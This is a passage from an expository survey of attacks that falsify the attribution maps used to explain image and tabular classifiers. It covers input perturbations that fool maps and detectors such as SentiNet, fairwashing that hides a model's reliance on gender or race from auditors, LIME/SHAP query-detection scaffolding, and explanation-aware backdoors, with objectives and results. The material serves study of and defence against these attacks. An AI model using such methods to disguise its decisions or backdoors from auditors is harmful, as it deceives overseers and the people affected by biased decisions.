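−log f_c(x′; θ) + λ · ‖h(x′; θ) − r‖²

subject to a limit on how far any pixel may move. Here f_c is the probability of the class c that the attacker wants, and r is usually the map of the untouched image. The attacker first runs an ordinary attack on the prediction for about 400 steps and only then adds the map term, because starting with both goals at once is slower.

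Zhang and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs on two networks, using four explanation methods that work in quite different ways:

- The plain gradient, which they attacked with a smooth substitute for ReLU's slope.
- CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, which combines activity in the last convolutional layer.
- RTS, which trains a second network to produce the map.
- MASK, which searches for the smallest region whose replacement with noise makes the class probability fall.

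The attack on MASK was the hardest to set up, because MASK searches for its map, and each change to the image changes the map it finds. Zhang and colleagues alternated between updating an estimate of the map and updating the image. About every 50 steps, they ran MASK in full to correct the estimate.

ADV² produced the chosen wrong prediction in 96 to 100 per cent of cases, about as often as an attack that ignored the map. To compare two maps, Zhang and colleagues marked the high-scoring region in each and divided the area of overlap by the total area the two regions covered. This ratio is called intersection over union (IoU). On one of the networks, the IoU between the original map and the map after ADV² was 0.65 for MASK and 0.93 for RTS. After the attack that ignored the map, it was 0.21 for MASK and 0.29 for RTS.

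A map counted as plausible if its IoU exceeded 0.5, a threshold borrowed from object detection. This is fairly lenient, since two regions of equal size reach 0.5 when two-thirds of each region lies inside the other. A person might well accept such a map, but an automatic detector could still pick up the difference.

The attack also worked on a competition-winning classifier of skin lesions, where the average IoU exceeded 0.62 for all four methods. A false but plausible map may be more useful to an attacker in this setting than on everyday photographs. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) note in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* that people who see the predicted label can often correct an obvious mistake. In a difficult diagnosis they may have to rely more on the model, and a convincing map can support the wrong answer.

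Zhang and colleagues then added a separate detector that compared the model's predictions before and after smoothing the image. It caught about 99 per cent of the ADV² images made for MASK and RTS. When they added a term to the attack that made the two predictions agree, detection fell to 16.5 per cent for MASK and 3.4 per cent for RTS, and the maps stayed about as close to the originals as before. A detector using another kind of smoothing still caught 51.7 per cent of the adapted MASK images.

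### How independently an attacker can choose the two

The map of the untouched image is a convenient target because it already fits the picture. Zhang and colleagues also tried arbitrary targets, choosing for each photograph a random wrong class and a map consisting of a single rectangle or circle at a random position. The attack still produced the wrong class at least 99 per cent of the time. The table shows the average difference per pixel of the resulting maps from the original map and from the target.

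| Explanation method | Distance from the original map | Distance from the random target |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| MASK | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| RTS | 0.49 | 0.07 |

For CAM and RTS, the attacker could choose the prediction and the map almost independently. The plain gradient was harder to control. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because an attack on the prediction relies on the gradient, so it is difficult to change the prediction and keep the gradient intact.

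They support this with a short proof about a version of integrated gradients that uses the untouched image as the reference. The scores then add up to the change in the output, so their absolute values must total at least that much, or at least 0.9 if an attacker raises a class probability by 0.9. But the proof does not limit where the scores lie. If a total of 0.9 were spread evenly over 150,528 pixel values, each score would be about 0.000006, which nobody would see. The two goals do conflict, but not enough to rule out an attack.

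Zhang and colleagues attribute the success of ADV² to a gap between prediction and explanation. In their account, each explanation method captures only one aspect of what the network does, so the attacker has to make only that aspect look normal. If this is right, an image made to fool one method should often fail against another. In their tests, images made for CAM gave maps that differed from the originals by 0.05 under CAM and by 0.18 under MASK. An ordinary attack gave a difference of 0.28 under MASK, so targeting CAM also made the MASK maps look more normal, but most of the difference remained.

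Vadillo and colleagues list this gap and the geometry of the network as separate explanations for why attacks work, but the two seem compatible. Curvature explains how a gradient map can change while the output stays the same. It is less helpful for explaining attacks on MASK, which does not use the gradient at the input as its map, but the gap applies to MASK too. Vadillo and colleagues consider it an open question whether the gap also exists in models trained to produce predictions and explanations together.

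### A patch that hides itself

ADV² may change every pixel slightly. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, instead changed one small square as much as they liked. An ordinary adversarial patch stands out in Grad-CAM, which is what SentiNet and Februus depend on. Subramanya and colleagues optimised a patch z to minimise

classification loss + λ · (share of the Grad-CAM map inside the patch)

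where the classification loss is low when the model predicts the attacker's chosen class. The patch measured 64 × 64 pixels in an image of 224 × 224, or 8.2 per cent of the area, and usually sat in a corner away from the main object. A completely uniform map would therefore have 8.2 per cent of its total score inside the patch.

Each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs had its own patch. Ordinary patches produced the chosen class 99.98 per cent of the time, and 76.3 per cent of the map's score lay inside them. With the hiding term, the share inside the patch fell to 6.8 per cent and the success rate to 77.9 per cent. On two other networks, patches with the hiding term succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, with at most 8.2 per cent of the score inside them.

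A square with conspicuously low scores could also reveal the attack. Subramanya and colleagues therefore changed the objective to raise the scores in the opposite corner and make the map more even. The patch then held 15 per cent of the score, about twice its share of the area, and the attack succeeded 83.5 per cent of the time.

They next attacked GAIN, a network trained with marked object outlines to make its Grad-CAM maps more accurate. The extra training did not help, as the hidden patch succeeded 94.7 per cent of the time and held only 3.2 per cent of the score. On the same network, they made one reusable patch for each of 20 classes and tested each on new images. No patch held more than 3.7 per cent of the score. The patch for "cow" succeeded 34 per cent of the time, and all the others succeeded at least 84 per cent of the time.

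The disguise carried over only partly to a second explanation method, which slides a black box over the image and records how far the class score falls. Under that method, the share of the score inside the patch fell from 80.4 to 31.6 per cent. That is still almost four times the share in a uniform map, so a defender using this method could have found many of the patches.

These results look better for the attacker than the tests by SentiNet's designers, whose own patches rarely achieved both aims, but the two measures differ. SentiNet's threshold is low, so it may still cut out part of a patch even when the patch holds little of the total score. Subramanya and colleagues showed that Grad-CAM can fail to highlight a patch, but they did not run their patches through SentiNet, so we don't know how often the complete detector would miss one.

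### Attacks that need only outputs and maps

All the attacks so far use the model's internals to compute gradients. Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022), in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, developed an attack called AttaXAI that does without them. It has the same goal as the attack by Dombrowski and colleagues, a chosen map with unchanged outputs, but it works by trial and error:

1. It makes a group of copies of the current image and adds different random noise to each.
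2. It sends each copy to the system and receives the model's outputs and the attribution map.
3. It computes how far each copy is from the attacker's goal.
4. It averages the noise patterns, weighted by those distances, to estimate which direction makes matters worse, and moves the image the opposite way.

AttaXAI never computes a derivative, so it does not need softplus, and the same approach could in principle target methods that are not differentiable, such as SHAP. But AttaXAI needs the map for every copy. A defender can withhold these maps by using them only internally and returning just the predictions.

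Tamam and colleagues tested five explanation methods on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They used 100 pairs of images per setting and allowed each attack 50,000 queries. The predicted labels never changed. In many runs, the map stopped getting closer to the target after about 25,000 queries.

It is less clear how closely the attacked maps matched their targets. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, the mean squared error between the two was 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ after 50,000 queries. If the scores in each map add up to 1, as in the tests by Dombrowski and colleagues, this error corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.00003 per pixel, which is larger than the average score of about 0.00002 in a 224 × 224 image. Between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, the error fell by only a third, while the difference between the altered and original images more than tripled. Tamam and colleagues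 show examples that do look like their targets, but acknowledge that a smaller error does not always make an attack more convincing.

They also found the plain gradient the easiest method to manipulate, whereas Zhang and colleagues found it the hardest. The attackers' goals explain much of the difference. AttaXAI keeps the prediction and is free to change the gradient, whereas ADV² has to change the prediction and leave the gradient looking normal. A ranking of explanation methods by robustness therefore holds only for a particular kind of attack.

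Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, replaced the long search with a single change. Their attack finds the model's second choice for an image, say "cat" for a photograph of a dog. From a collection of cat pictures, it takes one that the model classifies with very high confidence and computes that picture's map. It then blends the pixel values that scored highest into the dog photograph:

new value = (1 − α) · dog value + α · cat value

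If the cat image is blended into the dog image with a weight of α = 0.03, a pixel value of 100 in the dog image and 200 in the cat image becomes 103. The attacker cannot choose the resulting map, but needs only the model's predictions, its attribution maps and a supply of other images.

Pesce and colleagues compared the attack with random noise on ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-B16, a vision transformer, which divides the image into squares and relates them through attention. The table gives their results with α = 0.03 for DeepLIFT SHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values. The change is the total difference between the two maps as a percentage of the original map's total score, and it can exceed 100 per cent.

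| Share of the positively scored values blended in | ResNet-18: attack | ResNet-18: noise | ViT-B16: attack | ViT-B16: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.5% | 15.1% | 25.9% | 11.0% |
| 10% | 37.6% | 35.4% | 71.9% | 31.5% |
| 80% | 67.4% | 53.5% | 120.5% | 59.0% |

On ViT-B16, the attack by Pesce and colleagues changed the map about twice as much as noise did, which supports their conclusion that it significantly outperforms noise. On ResNet-18, the attack did little better than noise when it blended in 10 per cent of the values, and worse when it blended in 1 per cent. It also altered the image more visibly than noise did. For ResNet-18, the more important result may be how much noise alone changed the maps.

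*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) extends targeted attacks to the maps of CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text description. The attacker has only partial knowledge of the system. The perturbations are imperceptible, leave the prediction unchanged and also work on other architectures and explanation methods.

### Does a fragile map only reflect a fragile model?

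Ghorbani and colleagues themselves raise an objection to blaming explanation methods for these results. A gradient map measures how sensitive the network is at one exact input. If two almost identical photographs have different maps, both maps may be correct, because the network's sensitivity really differs between the photographs. On this view, the fault lies with the network, and researchers should repair it.

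Prediction-preserving attacks suggest that a map can change easily even when the network's predictions do not. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced whole maps while the outputs for all classes barely moved. When Pesce and colleagues used α = 0.03 and blended in 10 per cent of the values, the model's confidence changed by about 1.1 percentage points on both networks, but the map changed by 38 per cent on ResNet-18 and 72 per cent on ViT-B16. Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction that changes the prediction fastest with the one that changes the map fastest for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and concluded that the two can be at right angles. A network could therefore resist ordinary adversarial examples and still have maps that are easy to manipulate.

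If "fragile" means that the network's slope changes easily, the objection is correct for gradient maps, but it does not help a defender. A defender needs to know what caused a prediction, and a correct slope can be poor evidence of that. In the two-feature model, the gradient is correct at both points, but x₂ hardly affects the output at either, so its score of 1 at x₂ = 0 was misleading even before the attack.

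Still, even when an attack leaves the output unchanged, the new map may correctly show what caused the prediction. Subramanya and colleagues point out that the perturbation may have added stronger features of the same class elsewhere in the image. The network might then be using those features, and the map would correctly highlight them.

Their patch avoids this problem because the cause is known. Only one square of the image changes, and the prediction changes from, say, "French bulldog" to "soccer ball". The square must be responsible, so a Grad-CAM map for "soccer ball" that does not highlight it fails to show the cause. The network is also fragile, since a small patch can fool it, but a defender uses the map to find this kind of weakness, and here the map would lead them to look elsewhere.

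## How can a change to the model's parameters change the map?

Suppose a form records the same income in two fields, so that every input a model receives satisfies x₁ = x₂. The models

f = x₂ and f = x₁

then make identical predictions. For the input (3, 3), both output 3. But the first has the gradient map (0, 1) and the second has (1, 0). An attacker who swaps one model for the other reverses the map for every input, and a test on real inputs will find no difference in the predictions.

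Many other models would do as well. For any number λ, the model

f = x₂ + λ(x₁ − x₂)

also makes the same predictions, because the bracket is zero for every real input. Its gradient is (λ, 1 − λ), so λ = 1000 gives the map (1000, −999). The two scores always add up to 1, because the data determine how the output changes when both features rise together. They do not determine what happens when one feature rises alone, since that never occurs, and the attacker can choose it freely.

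Such a change affects the maps of all inputs at once, unless the attacker ties the effect to a trigger.

### Freedom away from the data

Real inputs rarely satisfy an equation as simple as x₁ = x₂, but they occupy only a small part of the input space. Most combinations of pixel values look like noise, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. Researchers call the part that contains realistic inputs the data manifold, and picture it as a curved d-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional space, where d is much smaller than D. In the example above, it is a line (d = 1) in a plane (D = 2).

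Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove that this leaves an attacker almost complete control over the map. Take any classifier g whose slopes are bounded, and any target map r. Then there is another classifier g̃, with gradient map h̃, such that for every x on the data manifold

g̃(x) = g(x) and (1/D) · Σᵢ (h̃ᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x))² ≤ d/D

The two classifiers have the same training and test error, but the second one's map is close to the target map. The proof has four steps.

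1. Near the manifold, describe each input by d coordinates along the surface and D − d coordinates that lead away from it. The coordinates leading away are zero for all real data, like x₁ − x₂ in the example.
2. Add to g each of these zero coordinates multiplied by the slope that the target map requires. The predictions on real data stay the same, but the slopes away from the surface now match the target.
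3. On a curved surface, this formula works only locally. Combine the local formulas using smooth weights that add up to 1.
4. Rescale the maps so that no score is larger than 0.5 in size. Each of the d directions along the surface then adds at most 1 to the sum of squared errors, and the other directions add nothing. Dividing by D gives the limit d/D.

If CIFAR-10 images, with their 3,072 values, lay on a surface with 30 dimensions, the mean squared error would be at most about 0.01. The theorem alone guarantees little when the target map is sparse. For example, a target with scores of 0.5 on 5 per cent of the values and 0 elsewhere has a mean square of only 0.0125.

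The theorem covers the plain gradient, Gradient × Input and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation. It shows that a suitable classifier exists, but not that a network of a given size can learn it. It also assumes that all real inputs lie exactly on the manifold.

Fairwashing means making a biased model appear fair by falsifying its explanations. *Explainable but Vulnerable* (Mia and Pritom, 2025) lists it among the notable attacks on explanations in cybersecurity. Anders and colleagues illustrate the danger with a bank that wants to hide discrimination. The bank's model computes a weighted sum of the applicant's gender (1 for male, −1 for female) and income, and converts the sum into a probability. The bank then adds a third feature, the tax paid, which in this example is always 40 per cent of income. For every applicant, 0.4 · income − tax is zero, so the bank can add 1,000 times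 this quantity to the sum without changing any decision.

| Feature | Original weight | Manipulated weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Income | 0.1 | 400.1 |
| Tax | 0 | −1,000 |

For this model, the gradient map is the weights. Gender's share of the total score, ignoring signs, drops from 90 per cent to 0.06 per cent, although its weight has not changed, because the weights on income and tax are now far larger. An auditor who knew the tax rule could detect this, because the contributions of income and tax almost cancel: they are 400.1 and −400 for an applicant with an income of 1 on the model's scale. Such a calculation would be far harder for an image model, which has thousands of approximate relationships between pixels.

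### Training a network towards a chosen map

For a neural network, nobody can write down the manipulated model directly. Anders and colleagues instead start from the original network g and train a copy g̃ to minimise

Σ ‖g(x) − g̃(x)‖² + γ · Σ ‖h̃(x) − r‖²

where both sums run over the training images. The formula resembles the one that Dombrowski and colleagues used to alter single images, but here the optimisation adjusts the parameters. ReLU is also less of an obstacle, because the gradient of a ReLU network does change with the weights, which gives the attacker a direction to follow.

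Anders and colleagues chose a target map in the shape of the number 42 and tested the attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing). On test images, the structural similarity between the maps and the target was about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. Accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent. The same manipulated network produced the false map under the plain gradient, Gradient × Input and integrated gradients.

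The idea of training a model to falsify its maps came from Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, who worked with larger networks and photographs from ImageNet. They fine-tuned trained networks, which means that they continued the training with a new objective:

classification loss + λ · map penalty

They tried four penalties:

- Location fooling pushes the high scores into a fixed place, a frame around the edge of the image.
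- Top-k fooling lowers the scores that were originally highest, as Ghorbani and colleagues did by changing the input.
- Centre-mass fooling moves the map's centre of mass, which Ghorbani and colleagues also did through the input.
- Active fooling swaps the maps of two classes. Heo and colleagues combined pictures of African elephants and fire engines into single images, and trained the network to highlight the fire engine when explaining "elephant" and the reverse.

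Each attack had a threshold for success. In centre-mass fooling, for example, the map's centre of mass had to move by at least a tenth of the image's diagonal. The table shows how often the attacks on Grad-CAM succeeded on images that the attacker had not used. The figures in brackets are the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Attack on Grad-CAM | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
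| Location | 89.2% (0.9) | 97.3% (1.9) | 81.8% (0.7) |
| Top-k | 96.0% (0.3) | 99.9% (1.4) | 98.3% (1.3) |
| Centre-mass | 81.0% (1.8) | 67.3% (1.4) | 72.7% (2.0) |
| Swap, map for "elephant" | 1.0% (1.2) | 76.0% (0.2) | 4.0% (2.7) |
| Swap, map for "fire engine" | 70.0% (1.2) | 87.5% (0.2) | 0.0% (2.7) |

The original networks classified between 72 and 76 per cent of the images correctly, so a buyer who checked only accuracy could easily miss these losses. The swap was less reliable than the other attacks. When Heo and colleagues used it against layer-wise relevance propagation instead of Grad-CAM, it worked about 95 per cent of the time on VGG19, about a third of the time on ResNet50 and never on DenseNet121. They suspect these differences are related to the networks' complexity, but note that their threshold may have been too strict, since some of the DenseNet121 maps looked partly swapped.

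The attacks carried over unevenly to other explanation methods. On ResNet50, location fooling aimed at relevance propagation also fooled Grad-CAM on 42.1 per cent of images, but location fooling aimed at Grad-CAM fooled relevance propagation on only 0.8 per cent.

Heo and colleagues also tried to fool SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image. When they produced convincing false maps on VGG19, the model lost about 10 percentage points of top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among its five best guesses. This fits the explanation that the attacker relies on freedom to change the function away from the data. A plain gradient depends on the slope at one point, but an average over noisy copies depends on the function in a whole neighbourhood, so the attacker has to change much more. Training a network to resist adversarial examples did not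 protect its maps in the same way, as Heo and colleagues fooled the Grad-CAM maps of such a network without losing its resistance.

The training objective used by Heo and colleagues rewards correct labels, whereas the one used by Anders and colleagues rewards matching the original model's outputs. A network manipulated with Heo's objective may therefore keep its accuracy but fail the stricter condition of agreeing with the original model.

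### Hiding one sensitive feature

Fairwashing does not require control over the whole map. It is enough to lower the score of one feature, such as gender or race. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, retrained existing models with the objective

L + (α/n) · Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢⱼ|

where L is the ordinary training loss, n is the number of people in the data, and xᵢⱼ is the sensitive feature j of person i. The second term penalises the model whenever a small change in that feature would affect the loss. They set α to 3 and trained for 100 steps.

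They tested the attack on four datasets about people, covering income, credit, bank marketing and the risk that a defendant reoffends. The next table shows the result for gender in the income data, averaged over ten runs. Rank 0 is the most important feature and rank 13 the least.

| Explanation method | Average rank of gender: before | After | People with gender in the top five: before | After |
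|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 6.6 | 12.6 | 1,985 | 0.1 |
| Gradient × Input | 4.3 | 11.5 | 4,485 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.9 | 11.4 | 4,511 | 5 |
| LIME | 4.4 | 10.6 | 4,029 | 29 |
| SHAP | 4.5 | 12.0 | 3,821 | 0.1 |

The penalty uses only the gradient, yet the feature almost disappeared from the top five under all these methods. The effect also held for people whose data the attacker had not used.

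Dimanov and colleagues describe the manipulation's effect on performance as a small change in accuracy, but it also changed many individual predictions. In the gender test on the income data, accuracy on test data fell by 2.7 percentage points, and the model's prediction changed for about 10 per cent of people. Across all the features they tried, accuracy fell by 2.2 to 5.8 points. In the reoffending data, predictions changed for up to 19 per cent of people. An operator who compared the manipulated model's decisions with those of the previous model would probably notice the difference.

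It is less clear how far the manipulated models still used the sensitive feature. A model can use a feature and have no slope in it. Let gender be x, coded as 0 or 1, and take

f = 3x² − 2x³

Suppose a model codes gender as x = 0 or x = 1 and outputs 3x² − 2x³. The output rises from 0 to 1 between those values, but its slope, 6x(1 − x), is zero at both. Since no real person has a value in between, the attacker can put the entire rise there. The gradient map then shows gender as irrelevant for everyone, although it decides the outcome.

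This trick does not work against integrated gradients. With 0 as the reference value, that method adds up the slopes between 0 and 1 and gives a person with x = 1 the full score of 1. Gender's rank fell sharply under integrated gradients too, so the manipulated models probably did rely less on gender, at least for many people.

Dimanov and colleagues argue that the manipulated models still used the feature, because they were more accurate than comparison models trained with the feature set to the same value for everyone. The attack had no consistent effect on six measures of fairness, and some models became fairer while others became less fair. The attack therefore hides the feature reliably without always preserving the bias that someone might want to hide.

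### Different behaviour on artificial queries

The altered inputs that LIME and SHAP send to a model are unlike real data, so an attacker who can recognise them can give them special treatment. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a model with two parts:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is a biased model, ψ is a harmless one, and a detector selects which model's output is returned. To train the detector, Slack and colleagues copied real records and altered the copies in the way the explanation method would. For LIME, they added random noise to every entry, so a yes-or-no entry coded as 0 or 1 might become 0.4. For SHAP, they replaced some entries with typical values from the rest of the data. They then trained the detector, a random forest of 100 decision trees, to distinguish the altered copies from the real records.

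Slack and colleagues made f as biased as possible. It used only race on data about 6,172 defendants in Florida and on data about crime in 1,994 American communities, and only gender on data about 1,000 German loan applicants. The harmless model ψ used a single feature unrelated to race on the first two datasets, and the size of the instalments relative to income on the loan data. They then checked how often the harmless feature replaced race or gender as the most important one, and how often the combined model made the same prediction as f on real data.

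| Data | LIME: cases fooled | LIME: agreement with f | SHAP: cases fooled | SHAP: agreement with f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loans | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

The combined model almost always matched f in the attack on LIME, but departed from it in up to a quarter of cases in the attack on SHAP. It can depart from f only when the detector misclassifies a real record as a query and passes it to ψ. SHAP's copies are probably harder to distinguish from real records because many of their entries keep their original values.

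The attack worked less well on SHAP when ψ used two harmless features instead of one. It then removed race from first place in only 67 per cent of cases for the defendants and 71 per cent for the communities. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the rule that SHAP's scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which tends to spread the scores over several features.

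The attack's success depends on the detector. In tests on the defendants' data, LIME still ranked race first when the detector was poor, but failed once the detector's F1 score, which combines missed queries and false alarms, exceeded about 0.8. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but more gradually. Changing how strongly LIME favours copies close to the original made no difference. Models built to fool SHAP sometimes fooled LIME too, but models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP.

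The combined model can pass an audit in which the auditor may only send queries, but someone who could open it would find a detector and two separate models. Noppel therefore classifies this attack as a manipulation of the whole system and not of a model's parameters. *The Unseen Hand* describes a more recent family of attacks that also work from outside the model, with no access to its internals. They gradually change the model's outputs, partly at random, to hide the influence of protected features, and are designed to avoid the detectable traces that earlier attacks of this kind left.

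### Class scores and final labels

*Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) shows that an attacker can also fool LIME by manipulating a single model. LIME fits its formula to the probability that the model gives each class. The paper's attack, Makrut, exploits the fact that these probabilities can change a good deal without changing the label the model assigns.

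For example, suppose a model with ten classes divides an image into two patches, A and B, and the attacker has arranged the following probabilities.

| Patches visible | Probability of "dog" | Highest other probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 | at most 0.10 | dog |
| A only | 0.20 | 0.09 | dog |
| B only | 0.45 | 0.50 | another class |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.90 | another class |

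The label depends entirely on patch A. If LIME weights the four copies equally, A's score is the average probability with A minus the average without it, or 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30. B's score is 0.675 − 0.125 = 0.55, so the map shows B as more important than A. If LIME had used the labels, coded as 1 for "dog" and 0 for anything else, A would have scored 1 and B would have scored 0.

Hegde and colleagues use the gap in three ways: to make LIME's maps uninformative for the entire model, to hide the features that drive an unfair model's decisions, and to produce a specific map when a trigger is present. They stress that the attack works even if the auditor can verify that the answers come from the model being audited. That check would expose an operator who answers the auditor's queries with a different model, but this attack uses only one.

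### Is the map false, or has the model changed?

One could object that these attackers have only replaced one model with another, and that the map correctly describes the new one. The model f = x₁ does have the gradient (1, 0), and raising x₂ alone would not change its output, as the map indicates. DFKI, a German research centre for AI, points out that an explanation method should react to the parameters, but an attacker can exploit this sensitivity. Passing a test for it offers no protection. Heo and colleagues note that Grad-CAM had passed earlier tests of whether its maps change when someone randomises the parameters, and they still fooled it.

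For the example with x₁ = x₂, the objection is largely correct. The two models give the same output on every real input, so neither map better describes how the model treats real inputs. A reader can still draw a false conclusion from the map. Suppose x₁ stands for an applicant's district and x₂ for the applicant's ethnic group, and each district is home to only one group. A model that uses the district then makes the same decisions as one that uses the group. The map (1, 0) correctly shows that the model does not use the group, but a reader might wrongly conclude that all groups fare equally well.

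Dimanov and colleagues construct a similar case, in which a model ignores age completely but still rejects the only deserving young applicant and accepts every deserving older one. The map is accurate, but it is a mistake to treat it as a test of fairness.

The bank's map, by contrast, misleads about changes that can really occur. A man and a woman with the same income and tax are both realistic applicants, and their weighted sums differ by 1.8 in both the original and the manipulated model. An applicant would need 18 more units of income, with the matching increase in tax, to make up that difference, yet the manipulated map ranks gender last. A map is deceptive in this sense if it misrepresents how the model responds to differences between real inputs. Anders and colleagues use the same idea in a defence that keeps only the part of the map that lies along the data manifold.

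By this standard, the attack by Slack and colleagues is also deceptive. LIME describes ψ fairly accurately, but f makes the decisions about real people. The same applies to Makrut if the reader wants to know why the model assigned a label.

Heo and colleagues also tested whether the attack on image networks had changed what the predictions depended on. They took a DenseNet121 network whose Grad-CAM maps they had manipulated by top-k fooling, altered parts of 10,000 images in the order the maps scored them, and recorded how quickly the class score fell. When they used the order from the original network's maps, the manipulated network's score fell almost exactly as the original's did. When they used the order from the manipulated maps, it fell more slowly than with a random order. The network apparently still relied on much the same parts of the image, and the new maps highlighted parts that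 mattered less than randomly chosen ones. This is good evidence that the manipulated maps were deceptive, although images with altered parts are unrealistic, so the test has some of the weakness that LIME has.

### Reaching the parameters through the training data

In all these attacks, the attacker trains the model or edits it after training. An attacker who only supplies training data has a harder task, because the victim trains the model to predict the correct labels, whatever map results.

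Noppel describes an attempt to plant a backdoor that also controls the map by slightly altering the training images while keeping their correct labels. For each batch, the group of images that training processes together, the attacker used about 100 optimisation steps to adjust the images so that ordinary training on them would push the parameters in the desired direction. This worked in some settings, but the attacker had to alter every training image, and a different model of graphics card or a different order of batches was enough to make the attack fail. By contrast, Schulth and colleagues found that a backdoor affecting only the prediction worked every time with 2 per cent of a class poisoned.

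LIME may be an easier target for poisoning, because the attacker can add images that resemble its queries and set the model's probabilities through their labels alone. If 45 of 100 similar images with greyed-out patches are labelled "dog" and 50 are labelled "cat", ordinary training will tend to produce probabilities near 0.45 and 0.50 for such images. Noppel's overview of attacks lists the training data as a way to carry out two versions of Makrut, the one that makes all maps uninformative and the one with a trigger. For the fairwashing version, it lists only direct manipulation of the model.

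Some honest developers also train on maps. They penalise the model when its map differs from the parts of an image that people have marked as relevant, so that it learns to rely on the object instead of the background. This is almost the same objective as Heo's, with the human markings as the target map. Noppel warns that such training might forge the maps by accident, so that the model still relies on the background but its maps no longer show it. The markings also give a data supplier a more direct way to attack, since whoever draws them chooses the target map.

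## What happens when changed parameters and changed inputs are combined?

A model that gives false maps for every input can be easy to detect. For example, if all its maps highlight the edge of the picture, anyone who looks at a few of them will notice. An attacker can avoid this by training the model to give a false map only when the input contains a trigger. The attacker changes the parameters once, then adds the trigger to an input whenever the false map is needed.

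A model with two features shows how such a backdoor can hide itself. Let x stand for the object in the picture and t for the trigger, which is either absent (t = 0) or present (t = 1). Compare

f = x + 10t and f = x + 10(3t² − 2t³)

In both models, the trigger raises the output by 10. The first has the gradient map (1, 10), so the trigger stands out. The second uses the same curve that hid gender in an earlier example. The curve is flat at both 0 and 1, so the map is (1, 0) with or without the trigger. The model f = x, which ignores the trigger, would give the same map, although the trigger can decide the second model's outcome.

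Researchers call a backdoor of this kind, whose trigger also controls the map, an explanation-aware backdoor.

### The first backdoors that control a map

*How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie* (Viering, Wang and colleagues, 2019) combines a changed network with a changed input. Grad-CAM adds up weighted grids from the last convolutional layer, so the attack adds one more grid to that layer. A small extra branch of the network fills this grid with zeros unless it finds a smiley sticker in the image, in which case it writes very large values at the sticker's position.

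The extra grid also needs a large weight in the Grad-CAM sum, which means that the class scores have to react steeply to it. But the scores must hardly change, or the attack would disturb the model's output. Viering and colleagues met both conditions by adding the same quantity to every class score:

ε · frac(c · s)

Here s is the sum of the values in the extra grid, and frac keeps only the part of a number after the decimal point. The result is a sawtooth function of s. It never exceeds ε, but the attacker can make its slope, ε · c, as large as necessary. With ε = 0.01 and c = 10,000, the scores rise by less than 0.01 and the slope is 100.

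On ImageNet photographs, the altered network was exactly as accurate as the original, at 71.6 per cent without stickers and 69.0 per cent with them. Its maps matched the original's when there were no stickers, but highlighted the stickers instead of the object when there were. The branch could have produced any other pattern. The attack's weakness is that anyone who compares the network's structure with the standard design can see the extra grid and branches.

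In *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, Fang and Choromanska (2020) changed only the network's weights. They trained it to classify all images correctly and to keep its original attribution maps for clean images. For images containing the trigger, they trained it to produce maps that highlighted a frame around the edge or gave lower scores to the pixels that had originally ranked highest. A single network could fool three explanation methods at once.

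Their triggers were also less conspicuous than a sticker. They used a popular photo filter on photographs of birds. On chest X-rays they used a moiré pattern, the wavy lines that appear when someone photographs a screen, so a clinician who photographs an X-ray on a monitor might activate the backdoor by accident. In a third example, a model predicted whether credit-card customers would default. Its maps normally ranked the credit limit and payment history highest, but they ranked sex highest when the customer's education and marital status were both "unknown".

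Neither of these attacks changes the prediction, so neither would help an attacker who wants a wrong label to get past a detector. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, took that step. Their attacker tampers with the code that computes the training loss, and never sees the training data or the finished model. A victim who trains on trusted data with a compromised software library would still end up with the backdoor. To hide the trigger from SentiNet, the code adds the penalty

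ReLU(m(x ⊕ T) − m(x))

where x ⊕ T is the image x with the trigger T added, and m is the Grad-CAM map for the attacker's class. The penalty is positive wherever the trigger raises a score in that map.

The backdoored network labelled 99.97 per cent of triggered ImageNet photographs "hen" and lost 0.3 percentage points of accuracy on normal ones. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov concluded that SentiNet cannot detect such a backdoor. They based this on maps that no longer highlighted the trigger and did not measure how often the complete detector failed.

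### One training objective for all three goals

Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2023), in *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, brought these ideas together in a single objective. They start from a well-trained model and fine-tune it on a mixture of clean and triggered inputs to minimise

(1 − λ) · L(x, y; θ) + λ · d(h(x; θ), rₓ)

L is the ordinary prediction loss, which is low when the model gives input x the label y. The second term is the distance between the model's current map and the desired map rₓ, weighted by λ. With λ = 0, this is the training objective for an ordinary backdoor.

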